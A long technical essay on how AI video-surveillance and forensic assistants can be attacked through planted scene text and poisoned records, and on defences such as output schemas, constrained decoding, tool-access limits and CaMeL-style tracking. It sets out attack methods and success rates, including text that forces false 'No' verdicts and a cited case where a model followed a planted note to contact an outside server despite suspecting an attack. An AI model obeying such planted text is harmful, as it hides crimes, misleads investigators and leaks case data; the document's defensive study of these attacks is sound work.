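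Giving every customer a different prompt would make an attacker's practice less useful, but it would also have drawbacks. The VESSI tests showed that rephrasing the question can change a model's answers even without an attack. If each department wrote its own prompt, two of them could reach different verdicts on the same footage, and neither could rely on the error rates measured by the other. Fixed wording lets a tester measure those rates once for a given model and pipeline. Someone contesting a match also needs to know exactly what the operator asked, and fixed wording lets a defence expert run the same question again and check whether the verdict holds.

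An operator can keep most of these benefits without making the whole input predictable. The instructions and the question can stay fixed for each release, while the software generates new random markers for every query and logs them with the prompt's version. The log lets an auditor reconstruct the full input, and an attacker still can't know the markers in advance. The operator would have to check that new markers don't change verdicts on clean material. Hines and colleagues found little difference between markers, though only in text tasks with 2023 models.

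Keeping the prompt secret offers limited protection. Hines and colleagues tell defenders to assume that the entire prompt has leaked, and a police vendor has another reason to assume this, because a court may order the prompt's disclosure. The vendor should therefore give its testers the prompt, let them revise their attacks, and repeat the tests whenever the prompt or the model changes. If the system is safe only while the prompt is secret, disclosure in one case could expose every other customer using the same release.

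## What an output schema prevents and what it lets through

An operator who can't stop a model from reading hostile text can still restrict what the model returns. An output schema limits the answer to Yes or No, or to a few named fields, which keeps a lot of unwanted output from reaching the rest of the system. But a suspect who wants to avoid an alert needs only a "No", and any schema for this task has to allow that answer.

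### Asking for a format, checking it and forcing it

The simplest method is to ask for the format in the prompt. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine models, uses several wordings. The most forceful one specifies the first character of the answer and includes a threat to reject replies that start with anything else. Asking makes a valid answer more likely, but even forceful wording doesn't guarantee one.

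Parsing, the method VESSI uses, checks the model's answer after it is written, so later software receives only Yes, No or Unclear, whatever the model wrote. But the parser doesn't affect which answer the model chooses, and the operator has to decide how to handle answers that don't fit.

Constrained decoding acts while the model is writing, by removing every token that would break the schema before the software picks the next one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the usual steps. The software converts the schema into a text pattern, then converts the pattern into a state machine that tracks how much of the answer is complete. For each state, it lists the tokens that could come next. As the model writes, the software looks up the current state and sets the probability of every unlisted token to zero. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation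 under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the resulting distribution, which in slightly different notation is:

$$q_t(w) = \frac{p_t(w)\,\mathbf{1}[w \in V_t]}{\sum_{u \in V_t} p_t(u)}$$

Here *p*ₜ(*w*) is the model's original probability for token *w* at step *t*, and *V*ₜ is the set of tokens the schema allows at that step. The indicator **1** equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. The denominator rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. The software then samples from *q* instead of *p*.

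*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that a mask removes tokens altogether, while a prompt only shifts their probabilities. If the software applies the mask exactly, every completed answer fits the schema, but the model isn't guaranteed to finish. If the schema has a free-text field with no length limit, planted text could keep the model filling that field until it runs out of tokens, leaving the operator with an incomplete record.

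### What the mask keeps out

A model restricted to Yes or No can't write a message, issue a command or add a field claiming that a supervisor has cleared the footage. The customer-database attack described earlier made an assistant produce a phishing email, which the assistant could not have written in a Yes/No field.

The restriction is especially useful when another model acts on the answer. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, 2025) built three agents in which one model reads untrusted material and another chooses the actions. The reading model can pass on only numbers, true/false values and choices from a fixed list. These can't carry a new instruction if the designer also limits the length of lists, since a long list of numbers could encode a message. In tests on shopping, scheduling and bug fixing, the attack success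 rate fell to zero.

That result depends on what counts as an attack, and Jacob and colleagues exclude attempts to mislead the model with false information. In their shopping agent, the reading model turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10. A dishonest review can still produce a score that misrepresents the product, although the agent limits the damage by taking the median over all the reviews. When a system judges a single camera frame, it has no other answers to combine, so a false value passes through unchanged.

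### Why a false "No" passes

A schema specifies the form of an answer, and "No" has the right form whether or not a fight is taking place. The formula also shows that the mask does nothing to correct the choice between valid answers. If both Yes and No are allowed, dividing them by the same denominator leaves their ratio unchanged:

$$\frac{q_t(\text{Yes})}{q_t(\text{No})} = \frac{p_t(\text{Yes})}{p_t(\text{No})}$$

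Suppose a frame shows a fight, and the model gives Yes a probability of 60%, No 15% and all other tokens 25%. After masking, Yes has 80% and No 20%. Now suppose a sign in the scene makes the model much more likely to write something else, so that Yes has 2%, No 8% and all other tokens 90%. The mask blocks the other tokens, but No now has 80% and Yes 20%. These numbers are invented, but masking preserves the ratio between Yes and No for any numbers.

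In this example the denominator falls from 0.75 to 0.10, so the model put most of its probability on tokens outside the schema. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) warns that masking distorts a model's output considerably when this value is low. An operator could log the value and review frames where it drops sharply. This signal would need testing on clean footage first, since a model may also give invalid tokens a high probability for harmless reasons, such as a habit of starting with a full sentence. It would also miss an attack that only makes "No" more likely.

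Masking can create a wrong verdict even without an attacker. If the model was about to write "No doubt these men are fighting", the mask may accept "No" and end the answer there. The formal reason, given in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), is that sampling through a mask differs from finding the complete valid answer the model was most likely to give. To find that answer, the software would have to consider how likely each opening was to lead to a valid ending.

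The closest measured parallel to a surveillance verdict comes from phishing detection, where a model decides whether a web page imitates a real login page. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) tested four models that had to return a true/false verdict and a reason in a fixed format. The test used 2,000 fake pages, combining ten brands, 25 planted messages and eight positions. Without planted text, every model identified every page correctly in five trials. When the pages contained planted text and the models had only a minimal prompt, the attack succeeded in 39.9% of cases against GPT-5, 64.7% against Gemma 3 27B, 65.1% against Grok 4 Fast and 84.7% against Llama 4 Maverick.

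In these rates, Koide and colleagues counted missing and malformed answers as successful attacks because such answers also break an automated detector. However, the most effective messages were false claims that the page had a legitimate purpose, such as security training. They succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. These claims don't need to break the format, because they can lead the model to put the wrong verdict in a correctly formatted answer.

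Koide and colleagues also tested a narrower yes-or-no question used by existing detectors: whether a page asks for login details. Planted text still changed or corrupted the answer on 20% of pages for GPT-5 and 25% for Llama 4, though each figure comes from only 40 pages.

### Following planted text through VESSI's rule

VESSI saves a frame as an alert if the parsed answer is Yes and the confidence score ζ reaches the threshold τ. The possible outcomes for a frame that really shows a fight are as follows.

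| Model's answer | Parsed label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with ζ at or above τ | Yes | Alert |
| Yes, with ζ below τ | Yes | Log entry only |
| No | No | Log entry only |
| "Uncertain", a refusal or any other text | Unclear | Log entry only |

Three of the four rows produce no alert, so an attacker has three ways to hide the fight. The planted text can make the model answer No, give an answer the parser can't use, or answer Yes with a lower score. Constrained decoding would prevent the unusable answer but not the other two. If the schema allowed only Yes and No, it would also turn an uncertain answer into a definite one, and the operator would lose a sign that something was wrong.

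The confidence filter helps little because ζ averages token probabilities, so it measures only how much probability the model assigned to its wording. A structured format can make the score even less informative. Suppose the software computes ζ after masking, and an answer contains seven tokens of punctuation and field names that the schema requires, plus one token for the verdict. Each required token has a probability of 1, so if the model chooses Yes with a probability of only 0.55, the average is (7 + 0.55) / 8, or about 0.94. A usable score would come from the verdict token alone, with its probabilities recorded before masking.

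False alerts can also push real ones off VESSI's ten-frame shortlist. Cavasin and colleagues ran each model on more than 150,000 frame-and-question pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL answered Yes to about 16% of frames on average. That is very roughly 24,000 Yes answers for ten places. In a published example, the model correctly identified a fight with a score of 0.93, and ten false answers with higher scores would push that frame off the list. At one frame per second, a sign that reliably triggers such answers would need to stay in view for only ten seconds.

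A working system would probably apply the limit to each camera or case instead of to a whole video collection. If the operator fixed τ in advance, false alerts wouldn't displace real ones from the list, but an officer would have more frames to review and might reach a real alert late.

### The chance of missing a whole event

To hide an event, planted text has to suppress every positive answer. Suppose the event is visible in *n* sampled frames, the model detects it in each frame with probability *r*, and planted text suppresses a share *s* of the positive answers. If the frames are independent, the chance of missing the event entirely is:

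$$P(\text{miss}) = \bigl(1 - r(1-s)\bigr)^{n}$$

The table uses Qwen2.5-VL's true-positive rate of 0.2535 for an event visible in 20 frames. It leaves out the confidence filter, which would cause more misses. The suppression rates are invented.

| Positive answers suppressed | Chance of a Yes per frame | Chance of missing the event |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 12.7% | 7% |
| 75% | 6.3% | 27% |
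| 90% | 2.5% | 60% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 77% |

Repeated sampling gives some protection against a weak attack. Text that suppresses half of the positive answers hides the event only 7% of the time, but text that suppresses 90% hides it more than half the time.

Treating the frames as independent is a simplification, and VESSI's results suggest that it makes missed events look too rare. Even without an attack, Qwen2.5-VL gave no Yes in about 13% of the fighting videos and 77% of the shooting videos, far above the 0.3% in the first row. Correlation between frames explains only part of this gap, because detection rates also vary by crime and some events are visible only briefly. If all 20 frames instead always received the same answer, the event would be missed 75% of the time without an attack and 97% with 90% suppression.

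### When planted text supplies the start of the answer

Many injections are meant to persuade a model to abandon its task. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, instead tried to control how the answer begins. Their planted text supplies the opening that the attacker wants, and the model often continues from there. The model can still answer the user's question, so the planted text doesn't have to override the operator's instructions.

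The study used 100 document images, each paired with an ordinary user question. The attacks had two goals, to reveal a private detail from the system prompt and to produce an exact tool call (a formatted request to run a function). Another model revised the planted text after each failure, for up to 1,600 attempts per image.

| Model | Private detail revealed | Exact tool call produced |
|---|---|---|
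| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82% | 85% |

On a single attempt, before any revision, text that described the attacker's goal produced a tool call 8.7% of the time on average, compared with 31.7% for text that gave the desired output. Revision mattered much more against the most resistant models. First attempts that gave the desired output succeeded only 4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7 and 6% against GPT-5.5.

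A tool call is hard for an attacker to induce because one misspelled name or missing argument makes it fail. A short schema gives the attacker less to get right, since a surveillance verdict may be a single word and the attacker can usually guess the options. Chen and colleagues likewise describe single words and short phrases as simpler targets than long, structured outputs. Constrained decoding may help the attacker further because it supplies the brackets and field names and leaves the model to choose only the verdict.

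The study didn't test verdicts, however, and they could be harder to change than tool calls are to trigger. A model can produce a tool call and still answer the user's question, but a Yes/No field holds only one answer, so the attacker's has to replace the correct one. The planted word also has to outweigh what the scene shows. The phishing results suggest that it can, but the rates in the table don't show how often.

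The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The researchers added the text to document images digitally, and success against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fell sharply when they reduced its size or contrast. Attackers who can't query the target model succeed less often. Tool-call injections developed on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 20% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 39% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Injections moved to a different image and question on the same model succeeded in 30% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini.

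None of the defences tested brought tool-call success close to zero on all three commercial models. A warning to treat text in images as data reduced the success rate to 36% for GPT-5.5, 11% for Claude and 14% for Gemini. Halving the image's resolution and enlarging it again reduced GPT-5.5's rate to 4% but left Gemini's at 57%. The most consistent method, which extracted the text with another model and marked it as untrusted, reduced the rates to 21%, 6% and 5%. The researchers did not adapt the attacks to these defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

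### A retail system with three verdicts

*Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (Yagersew, 2026) describes Paza, a shoplifting detector whose model can label a case as uncertain. Conventional vision software tracks shoppers and looks for signs such as a hand moving towards the body. When it finds one, it sends five cropped images of the shopper to a VLM. The VLM returns CONFIRMED, UNCERTAIN or NORMAL, with a score from 0 to 100 and a description of what the images show. Both CONFIRMED and UNCERTAIN raise an alert, and UNCERTAIN is meant to send ambiguous cases to a person.

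This is safer than VESSI's rule because an attacker who only makes the model hesitate still triggers an alert. Planted text could still make the model answer NORMAL, and cropping may make this easier, since text on clothing fills more of a cropped image and could appear in all five. Yagersew didn't test planted text. On 169 staged clips without it, the system missed 35 of the 86 thefts and raised false alarms on six of the 83 harmless clips. He attributes the missed thefts to the gaps between the five sampled images and expects better results in live use, but had not yet measured them.

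Paza's parser introduces another weakness by falling back on keywords when the model hasn't followed the expected format. This lets the operator switch between models that format their answers differently, but a keyword can appear in an answer without being the verdict. The sentence "this is not normal behaviour" contains "normal", and a description that quotes a shopper's T-shirt could contain a verdict word too. The result then depends on which keyword the code looks for first.

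An attacker could exploit this by disrupting the output format, without changing how the model classifies the scene. A safer parser would accept a verdict only from the verdict field and send everything else to review as a format error. Constrained decoding would make the fallback unnecessary if every model the operator might use supports it.

Yagersew assigns a numeric score range to each verdict, with NORMAL covering 0 to 30, so software could flag an answer whose score and verdict disagree. This check would catch ordinary mistakes and attacks that change only the score or only the verdict. But the model writes both, so injected text that controls the verdict may also control the score.

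Paza has one source of evidence that doesn't come from the VLM, which is the tracking software's earlier record of why it flagged the shopper. A sign that misleads the VLM can't change that record. An operator could have a person review a sample of NORMAL verdicts, favouring cases where the tracking software recorded several reasons for suspicion.

Paza also treats a failed request differently from a harmless verdict. If the VLM doesn't respond, the system retries up to twice within 30 seconds. Yagersew writes that this prevents suspicious cases from disappearing silently, but the system could still lose some in a long outage because its retries are limited and its queue holds 100 entries.

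### Schemas that make failures easier to notice

**An "uncertain" value is useful only if somebody reviews it.** In the earlier example, the event appears in 20 frames and planted text suppresses 90% of the positive answers. If one in five of those suppressed answers becomes "uncertain" and goes to an officer, the chance of missing the event falls from 60% to about 23%. This calculation again uses invented rates and assumes independent frames. An attacker who knows the rule will try to get a clear No, whereas without the rule any answer except Yes would be enough.

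Review can also become unmanageable. With one wording of VESSI's question, LLaVA-1.5 returned "uncertain" for 80% of the frames even without an attack, so sending each one to an officer would remove most of the benefit of automation. An operator can group neighbouring frames into one review item and test the question's wording on ordinary footage. Format errors, refusals and timeouts need separate labels, because a sudden increase in one may reveal an attack or a broken model. Koide and colleagues treat serious format violations as possible signs of manipulation. Constrained decoding hides that signal, although logging the denominator may recover part of it.

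**An evidence field should point to part of the image.** The model could return the coordinates of the people it labels as fighting, and the software could show that area to the officer or pass it to a separate detector. The field should allow an empty value, because constrained decoding would otherwise force the model to supply coordinates even when it had found nothing to point to. *Prober.ai* (2026) uses this approach in a writing tool, where the model must fill in every question but can leave the supporting quotation blank.

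Evidence fields are better at exposing false alerts than false negatives, because there is usually no image region to cite for a No. The operator could address this by having a separate detector mark every person and requiring the VLM to choose each person's activity from a fixed list. An answer that omits someone would then be incomplete, and a plainly wrong label would be easier to check than a No for the whole frame. The model could still give every person a false label, so the operator would need to test whether the extra questions make an attack harder.

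**The schema can include another field to flag text that seems to address the software.** *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) includes a filter that asks a model to remove injections from a tool's output and return a true/false safety flag with a reason. A surveillance schema could use a similar flag and send any No to review if the model flags such text. A model that has followed the planted text may also fail to flag it, so the lack of a flag is no reason to trust the verdict. The flag would probably miss many false claims too.

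**Free-text fields need the same caution as the original scene.** A description can satisfy the schema and still repeat a planted instruction. If the software passes that description to an investigation assistant, a second model receives the instruction. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by keeping free text in a variable that the user can read but the model choosing the actions can't. A surveillance system could do the same by showing the description to the officer and giving other models only the verdict, time, camera number and choices from a fixed list.

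Removing free text doesn't make the remaining fields true. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that in a related design, planted text can't change which actions the agent takes but can still change the content of an email. Some systems also need free text, such as an assistant that searches footage by description. It can at least label each description with the camera and model it came from, and treat any words quoted from the scene as untrusted.

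The names and order of the fields can also affect the verdict. A model writes its answer from beginning to end, so each field name becomes part of the context for the value that follows. *Schema-Key Wording* examines this by changing only the name of a field. A field called "threat_confirmed" might produce different answers from one called "possible_threat", even if the software treats them identically. If the description comes before the verdict, the model may consider the scene more carefully, but any text it quotes from a sign will also be in the context when it decides. A tester should compare both orders, with and without planted text, and repeat the comparison whenever someone renames a field.

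## What limiting function access protects

Unlike an output schema, which restricts what a model can write, limited function access restricts what the surrounding software will do for it. If the software gives a model no way to send messages, text planted in a case file can't make it email a suspect, however persuasive the text is. This limit is firmer than a system prompt because ordinary software enforces it and doesn't follow instructions in the evidence. But it covers only what the model does through its tools, so planted text can still lead the model to a wrong verdict.

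### From a proposed call to an action

To search a database or send a message, a language model has to write a tool call, which names a function and gives the values, or arguments, to use. In a plate search, the argument is a registration number.

The program around the model decides whether to run the model's function call. It can check whether the model may use this function, whether the officer who asked the question may see these records, and whether the arguments are acceptable. If the call is allowed, the program runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop that can repeat until the model decides the task is complete. Each repetition can bring in more text written by an attacker, so a harmless first search may retrieve the record that causes a harmful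 second call.

The permission check has to be outside the model. For example, a database account that can open only one case keeps that limit even if the model follows an attacker's instructions completely, whereas a prompt telling the model to stay within the case is only more text in its input. The check should also reject malformed arguments. In some runs by Breitinger and colleagues, the model passed the wrong search parameters, and the tool returned all the data unfiltered instead of an error. The model made this mistake without being attacked, but an attacker might be able to cause it deliberately.

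### What an attacker can achieve at each level

The table ranks six levels of access. Each level includes the ones above it.

| Access | Worst result of a successful injection | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | A false verdict hides an event or puts an innocent person under suspicion | Yes, if someone notices before acting on it and the footage still exists |
| Read one case | The model misreports the whole case, because planted text steers it away from some records and towards others | Yes, by reviewing the original records |
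| Search across cases | Confidential material from other cases appears in the answer, or the model links an unrelated person to the crime | Partly, since people may already have read it |
| Write notes | A false entry enters the file, where officers and other models later rely on it | Only by tracing everything based on the entry |
| Notify people | A patrol confronts an innocent person, or a false all-clear stops a patrol from responding | Often not |
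| Reach the network | Case data leaves the building, or a suspect learns of the investigation | No |

The order reflects how far the effects can spread and how hard they are to reverse. It doesn't always match how serious the harm is. For example, a false match from a model with no tools could contribute to a wrongful arrest, which is worse than a stray file on a workstation.

Tools can also be more dangerous together than separately. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* gives the example of an assistant that can only find and move files, but that planted text could still direct to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Blocking unapproved channels doesn't prevent such leaks if an approved one can carry the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a system allows email, an injection can send sensitive information in a plausible-looking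 message.

### A verdict can cause action without a tool

VESSI belongs in the first row of the table because Cavasin and colleagues give the model no functions to call. The surrounding software still uses the model's answer to decide which frames reach an officer. Each answer therefore works like a tool call with one argument, and an attacker needs to change only that argument. If another system sends a patrol whenever the model answers Yes, the model can send a patrol even if it has no functions to call.

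People, like software, can act on the system's answers. An officer may give up looking for a vehicle after reading "no match" or order it stopped after reading "match". An operator assessing a system's access should therefore list what staff and software do after each possible answer, including an error or no answer.

*Design Patterns* argues that once a model has read untrusted input, that input should not be able to trigger any consequential action. A camera alert can't fully meet this standard, because its purpose is to let events in front of the camera trigger a response. The operator can limit the first response to something mild, such as opening the original footage instead of dispatching a patrol. This reduces the harm from false alerts but not from a false No, which triggers no response.

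### Two attacks that needed extra permissions

Breitinger and colleagues tested two of the higher levels on a forensic workstation. Their model's connection to Autopsy offered 18 tools that could only read the open case, but the rhinoceros note still changed a conclusion. For two further experiments, the researchers added more tools, as an examiner might. For example, the model cannot save its findings through Autopsy, so an examiner who wants it to keep written notes has to add a tool for that.

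In the second experiment, the model could also write files in one folder and its subfolders. Following instructions in a planted note, it used its tools to find where it could write, then saved a false warning on the examiner's workstation that the disk image was badly corrupted and all its data was unreliable. Limiting write access to one folder protected the other folders, but the attack needed only one file. If nobody traced where the warning came from, it could cast doubt on genuine evidence. The examiner could check the claim by comparing the disk image's hash with the one recorded when the laboratory copied the device.

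In the third experiment, the model had a tool for fetching web pages and an open network connection. The planted note contained an instruction to contact an outside address before answering. The model's reasoning included the possibility that the note was an attack, but the model made the request anyway, and the researchers' server received it. A suspect could learn from such a request that someone was examining the device, even if the request contained no case data.

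Both attacks worked on Gemma 4 12B, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers reported no success with the rhinoceros note on the last two, so a model that resists a false conclusion may still carry out an unwanted action.

The examiner also had to approve the file write or the web request. LM Studio, the program that ran the model, requires approval for every tool call by default, but it has a one-click option to allow all tools. An examiner facing a long series of harmless file reads has an obvious reason to choose that option. It would make more sense to allow reads within the case automatically and require approval only for calls that write files or use the network.

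Network isolation, which Breitinger and colleagues describe as common and straightforward, would have stopped the third attack. If the workstation has to reach a licence server, a firewall can allow only that connection, although a more sophisticated attack might still exploit it. For the second attack, they suggest a built-in writing tool confined to a subfolder of the case, with limits on the size or frequency of writes. This would prevent an attacker from filling the disk, but the tool could still save a short false warning. The software could also mark every file the model writes as model output, so that nobody mistakes it for a message from Autopsy. None of these measures would stop the model from reporting a false conclusion.

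### Separating reading from acting

The limits described so far determine which tools a model has. An operator can also limit how much the evidence influences the model's use of those tools. *Design Patterns* describes six ways to do this and supports them with case studies rather than measurements.

The strictest form of limited function access lets the model choose an action but never shows it the result. For example, an officer asks in ordinary language where a license plate has been seen, the model selects a ready-made query, and the software displays the results directly to the officer. Text planted in those records can't influence the model because the model never receives it. But the model also can't summarize the results or use them to choose a follow-up search.

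A less restrictive design fixes the sequence of calls before the model reads any untrusted data. Suppose an officer asks the assistant to summarise an incident report and send the summary to a named colleague. The model first plans two calls, one to read the report and one to message the colleague, and the software blocks any others. An instruction in the report can't add another call, and it can't redirect the message if the plan also fixes the recipient, but it can still change the message's content.

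This design works best when the officer's request is specific. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested an automated attack on banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no added defence. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, 13.9% when the request was fully specified, and 23.2% for tasks in between. If an officer asked the software to "deal with whatever this report asks for", it could not choose its function calls in advance, because they would depend on a report that the attacker may have partly written.

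A third design uses a separate model to do the reading, as Jacob and colleagues did in their shopping agent. In the version that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, the planning model sees neither the records nor the reading model's answers. When the planner needs a fact from a record, it queries the reading model, which is quarantined and has no tools, and ordinary software stores the answer in a variable. The planner refers to the variable by name, and the software fills in the value when the planner calls a function.

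If a task covers many files, the software can give each file to a separate quarantined model and accept only Yes or No from each. A note in one file then can't change the answer about a photograph in another. This would probably have stopped the rhinoceros note, which changed an answer that way, if the models had been able to open the images. However, a model that reads one file at a time would also miss real connections between files, such as a receipt that contradicts a chat message.

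### How CaMeL tracks an argument's origin

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines a planner and a quarantined model with a record of where every value came from. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains, the planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the quarantined model when the program needs information from untrusted text, and tags each value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the function, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

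Unlike a list of approved tools, the policy can allow or deny a call based on where its inputs came from. It could allow the assistant to message a colleague whose name the officer typed but deny the same call if the name came from a seized phone.

CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, also checks the program before any of it runs. It ranks the possible origins of a value from most to least trusted: text fixed in the program, the user's request, outside data and output from the quarantined model. A value calculated from several others takes the least trusted origin among them:

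$$\ell(z) = \max\{\ell(x_1), \ldots, \ell(x_n)\}$$

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the values used to calculate *z*, and a higher ℓ means a less trusted origin. A registration number read from a frame therefore can't become trusted just because another step removes a space from it.

### A plate search with the attacker's argument

Suppose an officer asks an assistant to read a van's plate in a camera frame, find where else the van has been, and alert a patrol if it was near a recent burglary. Text in the scene makes the quarantined model return the plate number of a different van, belonging to someone with no connection to the burglary. The software then checks the proposed search.

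| Check | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the planner include a plate search before the software opened the frame? | Yes |
| May this officer search for plates? | Yes |
| Does the argument have the form of a registration number? | Yes |
| Where did the argument come from? | The frame, through the quarantined model |

The search passes the first three checks even though the attacker chose its content. The last check gives a reason for caution, but it would give the same result for a genuine plate, because tracking shows where a value came from and can't show whether it is true.

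The operator could block searches for any plate read from a frame, but this would prevent most of the work the system exists to do. *aiAuthZ* (2026) measured a similar loss in a small banking test with two models. A strict list of approved payments blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. The list had no measurable benefit in this test, because the attacks had not succeeded against either model without it. A strict list would block legitimate searches more often in an investigation, because many of the plates that matter are new to the case.

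A more practical policy would allow the search but require confirmation before the system does anything that affects a person. Nikolaou and colleagues give a comparable rule for computer security, in which the system can't disconnect a machine named by the quarantined model until a confirmation step has taken place. For the van, the rule would be:

$$\mathbf{AG}\bigl(\text{plate from quarantined model} \Rightarrow \mathbf{A}[\neg\,\text{alert patrol}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{confirm plate}]\bigr)$$

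**AG** means that the rule applies at every point on every path through the program. The part in square brackets means that on every path, the system doesn't alert a patrol until it has confirmed the plate. Before making any calls, CaMeLoT can reject a program that breaks this rule, then prompt the planner to add the missing step.

The rule requires a confirmation step but doesn't guarantee that the step will catch an error. If the same model confirms the plate by rereading the same frame, text in that frame can mislead it both times. An officer could instead compare an enlarged image of the plate with the registration, or the software could use a conventional plate reader. Neither check would detect a physical copy of another vehicle's plate, since the lettering on the van would match the search.

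Even the permitted search can do harm, because it retrieves an innocent person's movements and may leave a record linking that person to the investigation. The results should therefore keep the tag showing that a model read the plate from a frame, so that a later reader can trace the error.

Following the officer's request, the program alerts a patrol if the van was near a burglary, so untrusted data determines whether the alert is sent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a breach, because both outcomes were already in the plan. In surveillance, whether to send an alert is usually the whole decision, so an attacker can get the result they want even when CaMeL prevents planted text from adding steps to the program.

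### What these designs stop and what they cost

Choi and colleagues ran an independent comparison with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo. They added 108 attacks that planted false data without giving the model instructions. The planted text imitated the structure of the surrounding record, so the model could mistake it for information supplied by the software, such as an email's sender. The equivalent in a police database would be a witness statement containing text that looks like a separate entry from an officer.

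| Defence | Success rate of the false-data attacks |
|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% |
| IsolateGPT, which plans before it acts | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal tracking | 23.1% |
| Progent, which applies rules to tools and arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% |

Without any added defence, ordinary injected instructions succeeded in only 0.2% of 935 attempts, so a test limited to them would have made the undefended agent look almost safe. Planning first did little against false data because the agent still used that data to perform the correct task.

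Strict tracking also follows how untrusted data affects which branch a program takes. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence and 81.4% with Progent. Strict tracking would probably be hard to use for camera alerts. Every alert depends on an untrusted frame, so a policy that denied all calls that depend on untrusted data would block real alerts too.

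The result for normal tracking is partly due to a bug, which Choi and colleagues reported to CaMeL's developers. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's response, the value lost its untrusted tag. A license plate number read from a camera frame would follow a similar route, so an operator should check that the number keeps its tag.

Progent's results show how much the choice of attack matters. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites an evaluation with GPT-4o in which Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while ordinary task completion fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. The 22.2% in the table comes from a different model and probably different rules. But the attacks also differed, and false data is harder to block with rules about which actions are allowed.

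Other tests confirm that CaMeL completes fewer tasks when its protection is on. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that switching on its policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. They also identified gaps in its tracking. For example, CaMeL tags variables only on the branch a program takes, so a variable left unchanged can reveal a secret without being tagged. Their own agent, whose tracking is backed by machine-checked proofs, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with policy checks off and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

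CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because it plans without seeing the data. In tests on industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The planner needs the format of each tool's output before it writes the program, so the researchers added full descriptions of those formats. Open-ended investigations could be harder still, because an examiner often can't choose the next search before seeing the results of the last one. CaMeL seems better suited to routine requests, such as checking a known plate against a known list.

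*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, a successor to CaMeL that tracks permissions without splitting the work between a planner and a quarantined model. It completed a similar share of AgentDojo tasks and blocked every attack except one. In that attack, the agent booked the hotel the user had asked for but also quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended a different one. The policy allowed this because users may read public reviews. An investigation assistant could likewise follow every rule about tools and still repeat a planted claim to an officer.

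Access limits are still necessary even though newer models resist many injected instructions by themselves. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test in which attackers made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Even the lowest rate is too high if the model can send case data over the network without a further check.

### When one model gives instructions to another

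Some systems divide work among several agents, such as one that searches records and one that sends messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't necessarily protect the whole system. They asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A second agent retrieved the summary from a database that contained a planted instruction, and the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which sent the messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, including the planted instruction, and also emailed the applicants' information to an outsider.

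If a camera agent described a scene and a coordinator pasted the description into an instruction to a dispatch agent, the dispatch agent could treat words from a sign as an order from the police system. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks tool output from entering the instructions. The dispatch agent's planner would receive an instruction to pass on a description, but not the description itself.

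In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successes without CaMeL came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which the researchers say may reflect the particular attacks tested. They ran CaMeL without policies on the data passed to tools, so the 0.0% rate doesn't mean the messages were accurate. A dispatch agent could follow its plan and message the right patrol, but include a description that the attacker wrote.

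## Filtering scene text and inspecting the model's internal signals

A sign in front of the camera can change a surveillance system's answer from Yes to No even if the system has a protected prompt, a strict output schema and no tools. Operators can therefore add defences that act on the evidence or inside the model. A filter tries to remove hostile text from the frame before the model receives it. Other methods pass the whole frame to the model and try to weaken the effect of the text, or of a hidden pixel pattern, on the model's calculations.

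### How a text filter works

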